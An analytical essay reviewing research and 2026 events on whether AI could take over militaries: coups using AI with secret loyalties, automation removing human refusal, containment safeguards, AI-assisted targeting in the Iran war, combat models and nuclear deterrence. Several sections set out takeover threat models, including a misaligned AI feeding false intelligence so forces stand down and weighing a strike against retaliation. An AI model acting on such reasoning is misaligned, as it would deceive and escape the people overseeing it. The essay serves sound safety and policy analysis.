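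Even well-aligned AI could give one company power over governments. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but faster AI research would make a lead of that length matter far more. Human institutions and rival AIs might then be unable to defend against the leader's system. Planned Obsolescence says we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The police and the armed forces would depend on a single developer. If that developer had trained its AI to obey the chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, the effect would be much like having foreign double agents run the government. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

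A company might pull ahead in AI within months, while a military takes years to adopt a new system. When the lead opened up, most forces would probably still be using older models from several suppliers, along with a lot of equipment that has no AI in it. They would then depend on the leading company less than Cotra fears, which would lower the risk of their own systems being turned against them. But they would also be less able to resist any new weapons the company developed.

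One remedy is to keep several companies level with one another, but Cotra points out that this is hard to engineer and that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. Two other proposals seem more promising to Cotra: requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and requiring them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls against anyone secretly training them to do otherwise. A third party would need to check compliance with both. The first rule would make a secret lead much harder to maintain, but it might also make everyone more dependent on the leading model, since customers would have good reason to buy it.

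### The Pentagon's attempt to drop Claude

The US military has some experience of relying on a single AI supplier. Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on its classified networks. In February 2026, the Trump administration designated the company a "supply chain risk" and blacklisted it from federal contracts because it would not loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) cite press reports that the military struggled to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. In late October, they still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

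On May 1, the Pentagon also increased from one to eight the number of companies that could provide frontier models for its most highly classified networks, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

This is good evidence that a military can find it hard to stop using an AI system even when its political leaders want to, but much weaker evidence that a supplier can dictate to a military. Toh and Mullins judge that the Pentagon won the immediate fight, since other companies signed deals that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. The Pentagon could turn to those companies because their models were roughly comparable to Anthropic's, which would not be true in Cotra's scenario. Having eight suppliers protects it better against one supplier's refusal than against a flaw that similar training has produced in all their models.

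### Seizing power with obedient machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what a person could do with the same dependence in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power by force has traditionally needed soldiers, and soldiers can refuse. AI systems that replaced them might not. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors:

- A head of state or another leader could fill an institution with AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally.
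- Someone involved in building the systems could give them a secret loyalty that is hard to detect.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's, and use it to develop weapons, plan a takeover or gain control of a state's autonomous forces.

An AI, or the person directing it, might need to control only a fraction of the military to seize power. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could prevent other forces from intervening. A force strong enough to hold the capital while everyone else hesitated might therefore be enough.

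That precedent favors human plotters more than a misaligned AI. Soldiers who stay in barracks during a coup can expect the winners to keep paying them, and many may not care much which general is in charge. They would have less reason to stay there if machines were seizing power, unless the AI hid behind a human leader. Complete obedience to the commander would guard against a misaligned military AI, but a coup plotter would want the same obedience.

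### Why an army has no single point of failure

Torges explains how human armies have managed this conflict between obedience and independence. Orders flow down from the top, and each level turns them into more specific ones. An order to take and hold an island becomes thousands of smaller orders, such as steering a ship to certain coordinates or preparing a landing craft. This works because subordinates nearly always obey, but they keep a little room for judgement. They may question an order that does not fit what they can see, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. A corrupt or deceived general therefore does not automatically control everyone further down.

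Automation can remove this protection one level of command at a time. The US Air Force is developing autonomous "loyal wingmen", several of which fly under the direction of one crewed plane and will not hesitate over an order as human wingmen could. At the next level, Torges describes a lead drone that receives a general objective and works out the individual manoeuvres for a swarm. Militaries could repeat the process until one person commanded a fully autonomous force. That force would act very quickly and coherently, with no humans below the commander to refuse an illegitimate order.

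The danger grows long before that point, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force. Suppose the plotter of a coup needs the cooperation of 20 officers, each of whom has an independent 80% chance of going along. The chance that all 20 do so is about 1%:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

If automation reduces the number of officers to two, the chance rises to 64%. Real officers' choices are not independent, because officers watch one another and doubters may join a plot that seems to be succeeding. But two people are still much easier to win over than 20.

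States with nuclear weapons have faced a similar problem, since a handful of people control overwhelming force. Torges groups the safeguards they developed into three types that could be adapted to military AI:

- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic authentication and on protecting the systems that transmit orders.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach, and avoids a vulnerability that all parts share.
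- Soundness of command is a check on the people at the top. More than one party must agree to commit the force, or subordinates may refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reasons to want integrity and containment, which protect their control. They often resist soundness of command because it constrains them, but adopting it usually requires their consent. A president planning a coup would have the strongest motive to block its adoption.

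Containment seems more important than authentication against a misaligned AI. Authentication can confirm which system sent an order, but the military might have given a misaligned system the authority to send it. Suppose a fully integrated force has a 10% chance of turning against its government. If the military divides it into five parts, each with an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance of losing at least one part rises to about 41%, but the chance of losing three or more falls below 1%. The military would accept more small failures in return for fewer disastrous ones. The benefit largely disappears if all five parts run the same model, because whatever turned one part against the government would probably turn the others too.

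Allowing AI systems to refuse illegal orders would restore some of the independence that human soldiers have, but the systems could also refuse orders wrongly, either by mistake or because they are misaligned. Requiring two people to approve an order avoids this problem but slows decisions. Torges expects militaries to be under pressure to give up such delays, since autonomous systems do not tire and a country may feel forced to automate once its adversary has.

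### What militaries had handed over by late 2026

The fullest public evidence comes from the US war with Iran in 2026. US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Kane and Chaudhry, this was more than twice the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

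Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, includes an intelligence official's figures for each stage of this acceleration. Older image-recognition software raised the number of targets that analysts could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. In an eight-hour day, 100 people sharing the checking would each have a little under ten minutes per target, and ten people would each have less than a minute.

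The military averaged about 340 strikes a day, so the software could process targets far faster than the military hit them. The military had delegated much of the work of finding and ranking targets to the software, while people remained responsible for the use of force. Critics doubt that this responsibility always means much in practice, and they raised the problem of speed at a Washington hearing in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, warns that such tools can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human remains formally in control. The models' fluent writing and precise coordinates may make people too ready to defer to them.

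CNN reported in September 2026 on an incident during the Iran war that involved military AI, false intelligence and a Chinese ship. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, considers it alarming and contrasts such cases with that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that an apparent American missile launch was a false alarm. Petrov had reason to doubt the warning because it showed only a few missiles, and a real first strike would probably have involved many more. An officer who receives a detailed and plausible report from an AI system may have no comparable reason to doubt it.

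Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which governments have said they will not delegate control to AI. The United States and China stated jointly in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders would also have selfish reasons to keep this power. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", so a democratic leader who proposed to trust it with nuclear war could expect to lose office. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share such decisions, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. These are strong reasons to expect people to keep the final decision, but weaker reasons to expect AI to stay out of the intelligence that leaders would use to make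 it.

Drones are much less autonomous than their reputation suggests. Ukraine deploys about 9,000 a day, and Steckler finds that nearly all still depend on a human pilot. Many need a crew. AI can help to identify targets, navigate without GPS, and steer a drone towards a target that the pilot has already selected if the radio link fails. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that drones can't yet replace them.

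However, militaries have a strong incentive to automate further. Electronic jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, and AI-assisted navigation can raise the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300. If a basic drone costs $700, getting one to its target costs an average of $3,500 to $7,000 without the module and less than $1,500 with it. A person still chooses the target, and the drone uses narrow software rather than a frontier model that could form plans of its own.

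Most military users of AI do not use it to operate weapons. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, which gives Pentagon staff access to generative AI, has reached 1.5 million users. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. He sees an "adoption competition" between the United States and China, in which the military that best absorbs the technology gains the advantage. The interview suggests that AI will spread fastest in cyberwarfare, because it already happens at machine speed and has few of the logistical limits of physical fighting.

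US rules leave room for more delegation. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what is appropriate. Steckler calls the policy loose by design. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, says that although a commander holds authority, an autonomous system can act for seconds before anyone can intervene.

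The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also requires staff to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, and it created a board that can waive many requirements for testing, contracts and hiring. A presidential memorandum in June repeated that deadline and called for AI that is reliable and controllable, but Kane and Chaudhry found that it neither named an office to ensure this nor directed any money to the work. Despite this push for speed, the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August.

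### Steckler's objections to a rapid handover

Steckler argues that people who imagine a takeover of existing forces underestimate how much equipment a military would have to replace first. The United States has more than two million troops and roughly 750 overseas bases in about 80 countries and territories. Its forces operate thousands of combat aircraft, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is physically secured, needs people to operate it and has no connection to the internet. As one company commander among hundreds, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. In Steckler's view, a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with control of the whole internet and the power grid.

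Replacing such equipment can take decades. The Pentagon, for example, used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Steckler's Carnegie study sorts the causes of delay into eight categories, using autonomous drones as its main example. It also considers which of these causes would remain in a total war against a country as strong as the United States.

| Barrier | Example from the study | Likely effect of a total war |
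|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, although some units left the drones behind when they deployed | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Much faster decisions |
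| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | Drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | The worst shortages would continue |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew a year after the 2012 contract, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 | Faster testing, with some minimum standard |
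| Integration | A warship captain postponed an AI software update in 2024 because of uncertainty about using it in combat | Units would still need time to learn new systems |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Faster approval, though commanders would keep their authority |

Steckler wrote both the objections and this study, so the study's findings do not independently support the objections. But the study draws on interviews with defence officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers, and many of its examples are matters of record. Its findings make a convincing case that an AI could not have taken control of a decisive share of US forces in 2026, because the military had not connected most of those forces to AI. They also make an abrupt handover to AI in the next few years look unlikely.

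They say less about the 2030s. The study finds that rivalry greatly reduces delays once a country feels that its survival is at stake, and Cotra's argument also relies on rivalry. Ukraine cut its testing and approval time for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Cotra would expect seeing an adversary's superior AI-run forces to create similar urgency, perhaps before any fighting began. Steckler replies that urgency cannot immediately produce batteries, chips or trained units, and that a country might have to fight with whatever it had already built.

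Much also depends on how a military modernises, because it could keep every old tank and still create a new force that is highly automated from the start. The Army wants to acquire millions of drones within two or three years. Steckler expects most of them to be cheap machines that people operate, alongside a much smaller number of large autonomous systems. If so, the share of drones that can select targets and act without a pilot will be a better guide to the danger than the total number. Evidence from coups makes Steckler's forecast less reassuring, because a relatively small automated force might matter a great deal if it were near the seat of government and the rest of the army reacted slowly.

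Steckler's figures also cover only one military, which is exceptionally large and dispersed. A smaller country with fewer old weapons to maintain could automate more of its forces sooner. That might endanger the country and its neighbours, but it would not give an AI control over everyone else.

Some of the delays are useful. Steckler wants the Pentagon to speed up purchasing and training but preserve testing and human accountability for the use of force. In May 2025, the Pentagon instead cut the staff of its main weapons-testing office by nearly 74%. Steckler warns that soldiers may reject systems they cannot trust, so weaker testing could slow adoption. If soldiers used the systems anyway, the cuts would reduce the chance of finding a dangerous fault before a war.

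### Persuading leaders to stand down

An AI might also win without controlling many weapons if it could get leaders to keep their forces out of the fight. Steckler suggests, for example, that it might frighten them into this by controlling the US nuclear arsenal. The history of coups gives this idea some support, because plotters have often relied on most of the army doing nothing. An order to stay in barracks is also easier to obey than an order to attack, since soldiers with doubts can wait for an explanation.

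There is little direct evidence that an AI could do the same to a government. The agent that deceived volunteer software maintainers in AISI's tests was asking for something routine, and a head of state could check a threat with advisers, intelligence agencies and allies. Leaders are reluctant to share control of nuclear weapons, which makes the most frightening threat hard to carry out. Subordinates would also have to obey an order to surrender, and some officers could refuse because they have the independence that Torges values in humans.

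Deception may be more plausible than open coercion. A military that relies on AI to interpret intelligence could hold its forces back because the system falsely reported that no attack was under way. Commanders can reduce this risk by keeping information sources that bypass the AI, but these cost money, take time, and will seem wasteful as long as the AI's reports are accurate.

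## Would superior AI be enough to win a war?

An AI that built or took over an army of machines would still have to win a war with it. Takeover scenarios tend to assume that the more intelligent side wins. Strategists who write about AI mostly treat intelligence as one of several advantages, and think an opponent may be able to offset it.

In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith defines strategy as working out how means serve political ends when opponents react and much remains uncertain. Intelligence, the capacity to acquire, organise and reason from information, is narrower. Smith expects judgement to matter more as AI makes intelligence abundant. Smith leaves open whether an AI could exercise judgement too, so the distinction does not guarantee human generals an edge, but it does mean that an AI that produces excellent analysis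 might still choose badly.

Andrew Lohn writes in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* that to win with better AI, one side has to develop it, deploy it, gain a specific advantage from it and turn that advantage into victory while an adversary tries to prevent this. The advantage may be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive. Lohn expects some decisive advantages but not many, because other bottlenecks remain, adversaries find countermeasures, and a lead in AI may be too small and brief to be decisive.

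Many insiders think a military with superior AI is most likely to fail at deploying it. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. This obstacle matters less for an AI that commands its own machines, because it doesn't have to persuade officers to use it.

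### Quantity and quality

In January 2026, RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, published a more detailed analysis, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. In it, Burdette and six co-authors (2026) consider quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They assume that neither side has a monopoly on advanced AI, so their findings apply to a takeover only if the human side still has capable AI that it can trust. The assumption would fail if the AI systems on both sides were misaligned and cooperated with each other.

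In the first competition, they find that AI favours quantity. The United States has long preferred small numbers of excellent weapons, such as the F-35 fighter at about $80 million each. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the study, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, autonomous aircraft could change this because they need no trained pilot, ejection seat or life support, and a military can store them for years like missiles. Cheap drones can also now strike with an accuracy that once required an expensive cruise missile.

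The argument relies on a model of attrition that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed around the start of the First World War. Suppose A units of effectiveness a fight B units of effectiveness b, and every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are firing and how good they are:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. Each side's strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

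For example, 100 units of effectiveness 4 have a strength of 4 × 100² = 40,000. So do 200 units of effectiveness 1, and the two forces would wipe each other out. But 300 of the weaker units have a strength of 90,000. They win, and the number left is

√(90,000 − 40,000) ≈ 224

They lose only 76 units in destroying 100 better ones.

RAND gives the example of the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War that was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage, since 3² = 9. Burdette and colleagues think a ninefold quality advantage is about the most anyone can expect over a sophisticated opponent. ScienceBlog imagines 300 autonomous fighters with the same advantage facing 950 cheap drones. The fighters' strength is 810,000 (9 × 300²) and the drones' is 902,500 (950²), so the drones win with about 304 left.

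Numerical superiority used to be the expensive way to win, but robotic aircraft could make it cheaper. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. A military could therefore match a ninefold advantage in quality by buying three robotic fighters for each J-20, at 64% of the cost.

An AI that could out-think its opponents but not out-produce them would do badly in such a war, so this finding makes its industrial output more important. The finding depends on the ninefold ceiling. If superior AI could make each weapon 100 times as effective, the other side would need ten times the numbers, which would cost more than twice as much at RAND's prices.

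### When numbers are not enough

The square law fits some kinds of fighting better than others. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) associates it with direct fire, in which units shoot at enemies they can see. The paper uses linear laws, in which strength is effectiveness times numbers, for ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire. In hand-to-hand fighting in a narrow pass, for instance, the soldiers at the back cannot reach the enemy. Artillery that fires blindly into an area does more damage when more troops are there, which cancels one of the benefits of numbers.

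The same forces can produce completely different results. The table shows 100 units with effectiveness 4 against 300 units with effectiveness 1.

| How they fight | Result |
|---|---|
| All at once, square law | The 300 win with about 224 left |
| The 300 arrive in three separate groups of 100, square law | The 100 win with 50 left |
| Linear law | The 100 win with 25 left |
| A surprise attack destroys 100 of the 300 before the rest can fire, then the square law applies | Both sides wipe each other out |

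Terrain and supply can have similar effects. A mountain range may force a large army to attack in small groups, and units without fuel or ammunition add little to its strength. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation* adds weather, errors of judgement, equipment failures and luck.

This is why ScienceBlog goes too far in writing that the cheaper swarm wins "every time". It describes the superior fighters as killing nine enemies for every one they lose. If they kept up that ratio, they would destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 aircraft. Under the square law, being outnumbered lowers the ratio to less than three to one at the start of the battle. The swarm wins only if enough of its drones can fight at the same time.

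For missile attacks, Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, supplements Lanchester's laws with the salvo equations of the naval analyst Wayne Hughes. These assume that defences stop a certain number of incoming weapons and only the excess does damage. If a ship can stop ten missiles, a salvo of ten does nothing and a salvo of 12 scores two hits. A modest increase in numbers can turn complete failure into success, which helps explain why the owners of expensive ships worry about cheap weapons.

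### How skill changes the result

In all these models, effectiveness is a fixed number, but in practice it depends on how well a force fights. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their forces explains victory and defeat better than numbers or technology. By 1918, the armies of the First World War had learned to survive enormous firepower by using cover, dispersing, suppressing the enemy with fire and moving in small independent units. Defenders spread their positions in depth and kept reserves. Biddle calls this the modern system. An army that has mastered it can withstand much better weapons that would cause terrible losses in an army that hasn't. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks than the Germans and control of the air, but a deep German defence stopped them.

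The Gulf War of 1991 seems to support the opposite view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses it to illustrate a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. A US-led coalition that barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because superintelligence might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

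Biddle had explained the same war differently in a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*. Iraqi units made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions poorly, and the coalition's technology allowed its well-trained crews to exploit those mistakes. In Biddle's view, neither the better technology nor the Iraqi mistakes alone would have produced such a one-sided result. If that is right, the loss of about 97 Iraqi tanks for each coalition tank is a poor guide to how much a technological lead would help against a skilled opponent.

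Biddle's argument does not clearly favour human armies, though. Using forces well is a skill, and a superior AI might be much better at it. This is one reason researchers study how models perform in wargames. Armies spend years teaching the modern system to new soldiers, and many never master it, while an AI could copy a successful tactic to every machine it controlled. Even so, a brilliant attacker would find fewer weaknesses to exploit in an army already good at dispersing and hiding.

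### Hiding, command and hacking

RAND expects the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken, because although better sensors and faster analysis should make hiding harder, AI can also help the side that is hiding. Burdette and colleagues describe "fog of war machines", systems that would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements to confuse the enemy's analysis. Famous deceptions of the past, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs, but AI could make deception a routine part of every operation.

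Another argument is mathematical. Combining data from many sensors into one accurate picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. ScienceBlog reports that more processing power therefore cannot guarantee an answer in time. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems and a commander rarely needs a perfect one. RAND's other argument, that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have, is better. If nobody has observed where a unit went, the AI can only estimate where it is likely to be, and the unit's commander can try to make its best guess wrong.

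Human forces could hide from an AI hunting them, and an AI could use the same techniques to conceal its own preparations.

RAND expects militaries to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, rather than use AI to create a single brilliant commander who directs everything or swarms that decide for themselves. RAND's reason is that units at the front and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, however intelligent both are. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, likewise treat this difference in knowledge as a defining feature of mission command. They propose using AI to condense reports on their way up and turn them into concise guidance on the way down.

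An AI force might have an advantage here because its units could exchange far more information than human units and would all reason in much the same way. But jamming would cut machines off from each other too. The AI would then have to trust separated copies to act sensibly on their own, as human commanders have to trust junior officers.

RAND is most optimistic about cyber defence. Defenders now have to protect millions of lines of code, while an attacker needs to find only one flaw. AI could reduce the attacker's advantage by helping developers remove flaws before they release their software, as Buterin also hopes. But the AI systems themselves become targets, and an intruder who takes over the AI that monitors a network may gain access to everything it protects.

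*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to say that attackers or defenders have the advantage overall. An advantage for attackers can mean that they do more damage, that their targets are more vulnerable, that their threats work better or that attacking takes less effort. The distinction matters for takeover because an AI might enter thousands of networks with little effort and still be unable to stop an army from fighting, since most US military equipment is offline, as Steckler argued in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*.

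Burdette and colleagues draw on all four findings to recommend that the US military use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. They expect the reorganisation to be as difficult as the technology, and think the advantage may go to whichever side manages the transition best. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) similarly argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological, and that scarcity can push adversaries towards more lethal choices than a well-funded procurement system makes.

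### What Ukraine and Iran have shown

Cheap, precise weapons changed the war at sea between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine had hardly any navy, but within about two years it had sunk 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and damaged dozens more with drone boats and anti-ship missiles. A drone boat that costs $300,000 can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions.

Drones have also transformed the fighting on land, but neither army has won quickly with them. In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Back in the Trenches*, Biddle argued that the war was more like earlier wars than a revolution in warfare. Attacks had succeeded against thin defences and failed against deep, well-prepared ones. Both sides have used far more drones since then, so his conclusion may need revising, but the lack of a rapid breakthrough is consistent with it.

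Advantages in the war in Ukraine have tended not to last. As Scharre (2024) observed in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, both sides invested in jamming the radio links between drones and their pilots. Ukraine responded with drones that lock on to the image of a target, which defeated the Russian jamming, according to NDU Press (2026). Expensive weapons have used this technique since the 1970s, but now a US start-up and a Ukrainian manufacturer could mass-produce it. Davis relates this kind of competition to the Red Queen effect, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

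Technology also spreads to other countries. The United States once had a near-monopoly on precision strikes, but CNAS (2025) finds that cheap drones have ended it and expects drones to threaten American forces in any future conflict. But the near-monopoly lasted decades, and an AI would need its advantage for much less time.

The United States had a clear advantage in AI in Iran, but *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) concludes that strategic air power failed there. The campaign averaged about 500 targets a day in its opening weeks, and the Air Force aims to reach 1,000 an hour. At that rate, people considering targets one at a time would have less than four seconds for each.

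Speed also had terrible consequences. On the first day, the bombing killed 150 people, 120 of them children, at an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. Arquilla writes that the AI had used data from before the school opened a decade earlier, and that nobody checked the latest satellite images before approving the strike. The software calculated quickly, but the people using it failed to exercise the judgement that Smith describes.

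Arquilla is a long-standing critic of the American way of war, and bombing campaigns often failed to achieve their political aims before AI existed. A government can lose thousands of buildings and still refuse to give in. An AI that only wanted to destroy weapons would not need the other side to give in, so Iran is less informative about that case. But if it wanted people to obey it afterwards, it would have the same difficulty as the Air Force in getting them to submit.

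Neither war has tested a large lead in general AI. Both wars are good evidence that today's AI does not win wars by itself, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could design new weapons.

### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

An AI that could defeat every conventional army would still face nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage that AI might provide. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most conflicts but leave nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also overcome deterrence and leave rivals at its holder's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly comes close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

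Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on the ability to launch a second strike, which means retaliating after being attacked. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union attacked because each expected the other to destroy it in response. To prevent such retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy, disable or intercept nearly everything the defender could use to strike back.

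"Nearly" may not be good enough. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of eliminating each one. On average, three survive, and the chance that none does is only about 5%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the attacker's missile defences also stop 90% of the surviving weapons, the chance that none gets through rises to about 74%. That still leaves about a 26% chance of at least one nuclear explosion on the attacker's territory. Real outcomes would not be independent, because one breakthrough might expose a whole fleet of submarines, or one effective countermeasure might protect it.

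Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome these odds. In his view, a state with a lead of a couple of years could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage them with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. It could then destroy a rival's military power without suffering significant casualties. He considers it plausible that a lead of only months would suffice if AI improved quickly enough. He acknowledges unknown scientific limits and "many frictions", but considers them unlikely to change the outcome.

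*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large AI lead could undermine mutual assured destruction. Military planners have long considered a first strike that would cripple an enemy's nuclear forces, and such an attack could start and end a war between great powers within hours.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more sceptical. They agree that a state whose AI undermined nuclear deterrence could threaten and dominate its rivals as no other state can. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), they conclude that AI probably won't undermine deterrence.

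RAND's argument about hiding applies here, because the owner of a submarine fleet can use AI to conceal it just as an adversary can use AI to search for it. Searching is harder in one important respect, since the attacker has to find almost every weapon and the defender needs only a few to survive. The attacker also can't rehearse a disarming strike against a real opponent, so a leader would have to trust an untested plan on the advice of an AI that might be wrong or dishonest.

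The defender may still run out of time to adapt. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but the science of detection would be 50 years ahead of where planners expected it to be at the end of that submarine's life. The example assumes the tenfold speed-up, and finding a way to detect submarines is easier than covering an ocean with detectors. But it shows why a deterrent that is safe today may not stay safe for the life of the equipment.

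The sceptics seem to have the better case if the lead lasts only months, because an attacker has to build and deploy the new systems as well as invent them. Aschenbrenner's case becomes much stronger if the leader stays several years ahead and nobody notices what it is building. Nobody knows which side is right about the cases in between. None of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed felt confident predicting how AI would affect international security.

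A misaligned AI might also be harder to deter than a government. In Carlsmith's framework, suppose an AI values success at 100 and cooperation at 60, and has the 74% chance of escaping retaliation from the example above. If a nuclear response would destroy everything it cared about, so that it valued failure at −100, the attempt would be worth only 48 on average and the AI would do better to cooperate. If it valued failure at 0, the attempt would be worth 74, so it would do better to make the attempt. An AI that depended on a few power stations and chip factories would have a lot to lose from retaliation. An AI that had copies in many countries and did not value human lives might have less to lose, and a country retaliating against it might have to bomb data centres on its own soil.

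### Would rivals wait?

A lead in AI takes time to turn into weapons, and other states can act in the meantime. Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, by covert cyberattacks or, in the extreme, by physical strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

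By their argument, rivals would have a reason to stop the project even if they did not know whether the AI was aligned. An AI that its developers controlled would threaten other states directly, and one that escaped control would endanger everyone.

The historical precedents they cite are mixed. After the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, even though it had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, and both got the bomb. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state that bombed data centres in the United States or China would have to expect a much more dangerous response. Covert sabotage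 therefore seems more likely than open attack, but it might only delay a project.

Rivals also have to notice the lead in time. Satellites can spot a new data centre, but not a discovery that makes existing chips far more productive. Outsiders learned how much Anthropic's research had accelerated only because the company gave METR access. Intelligence agencies may learn more than the public, but they would still have to persuade a leader to risk a war based on a forecast.

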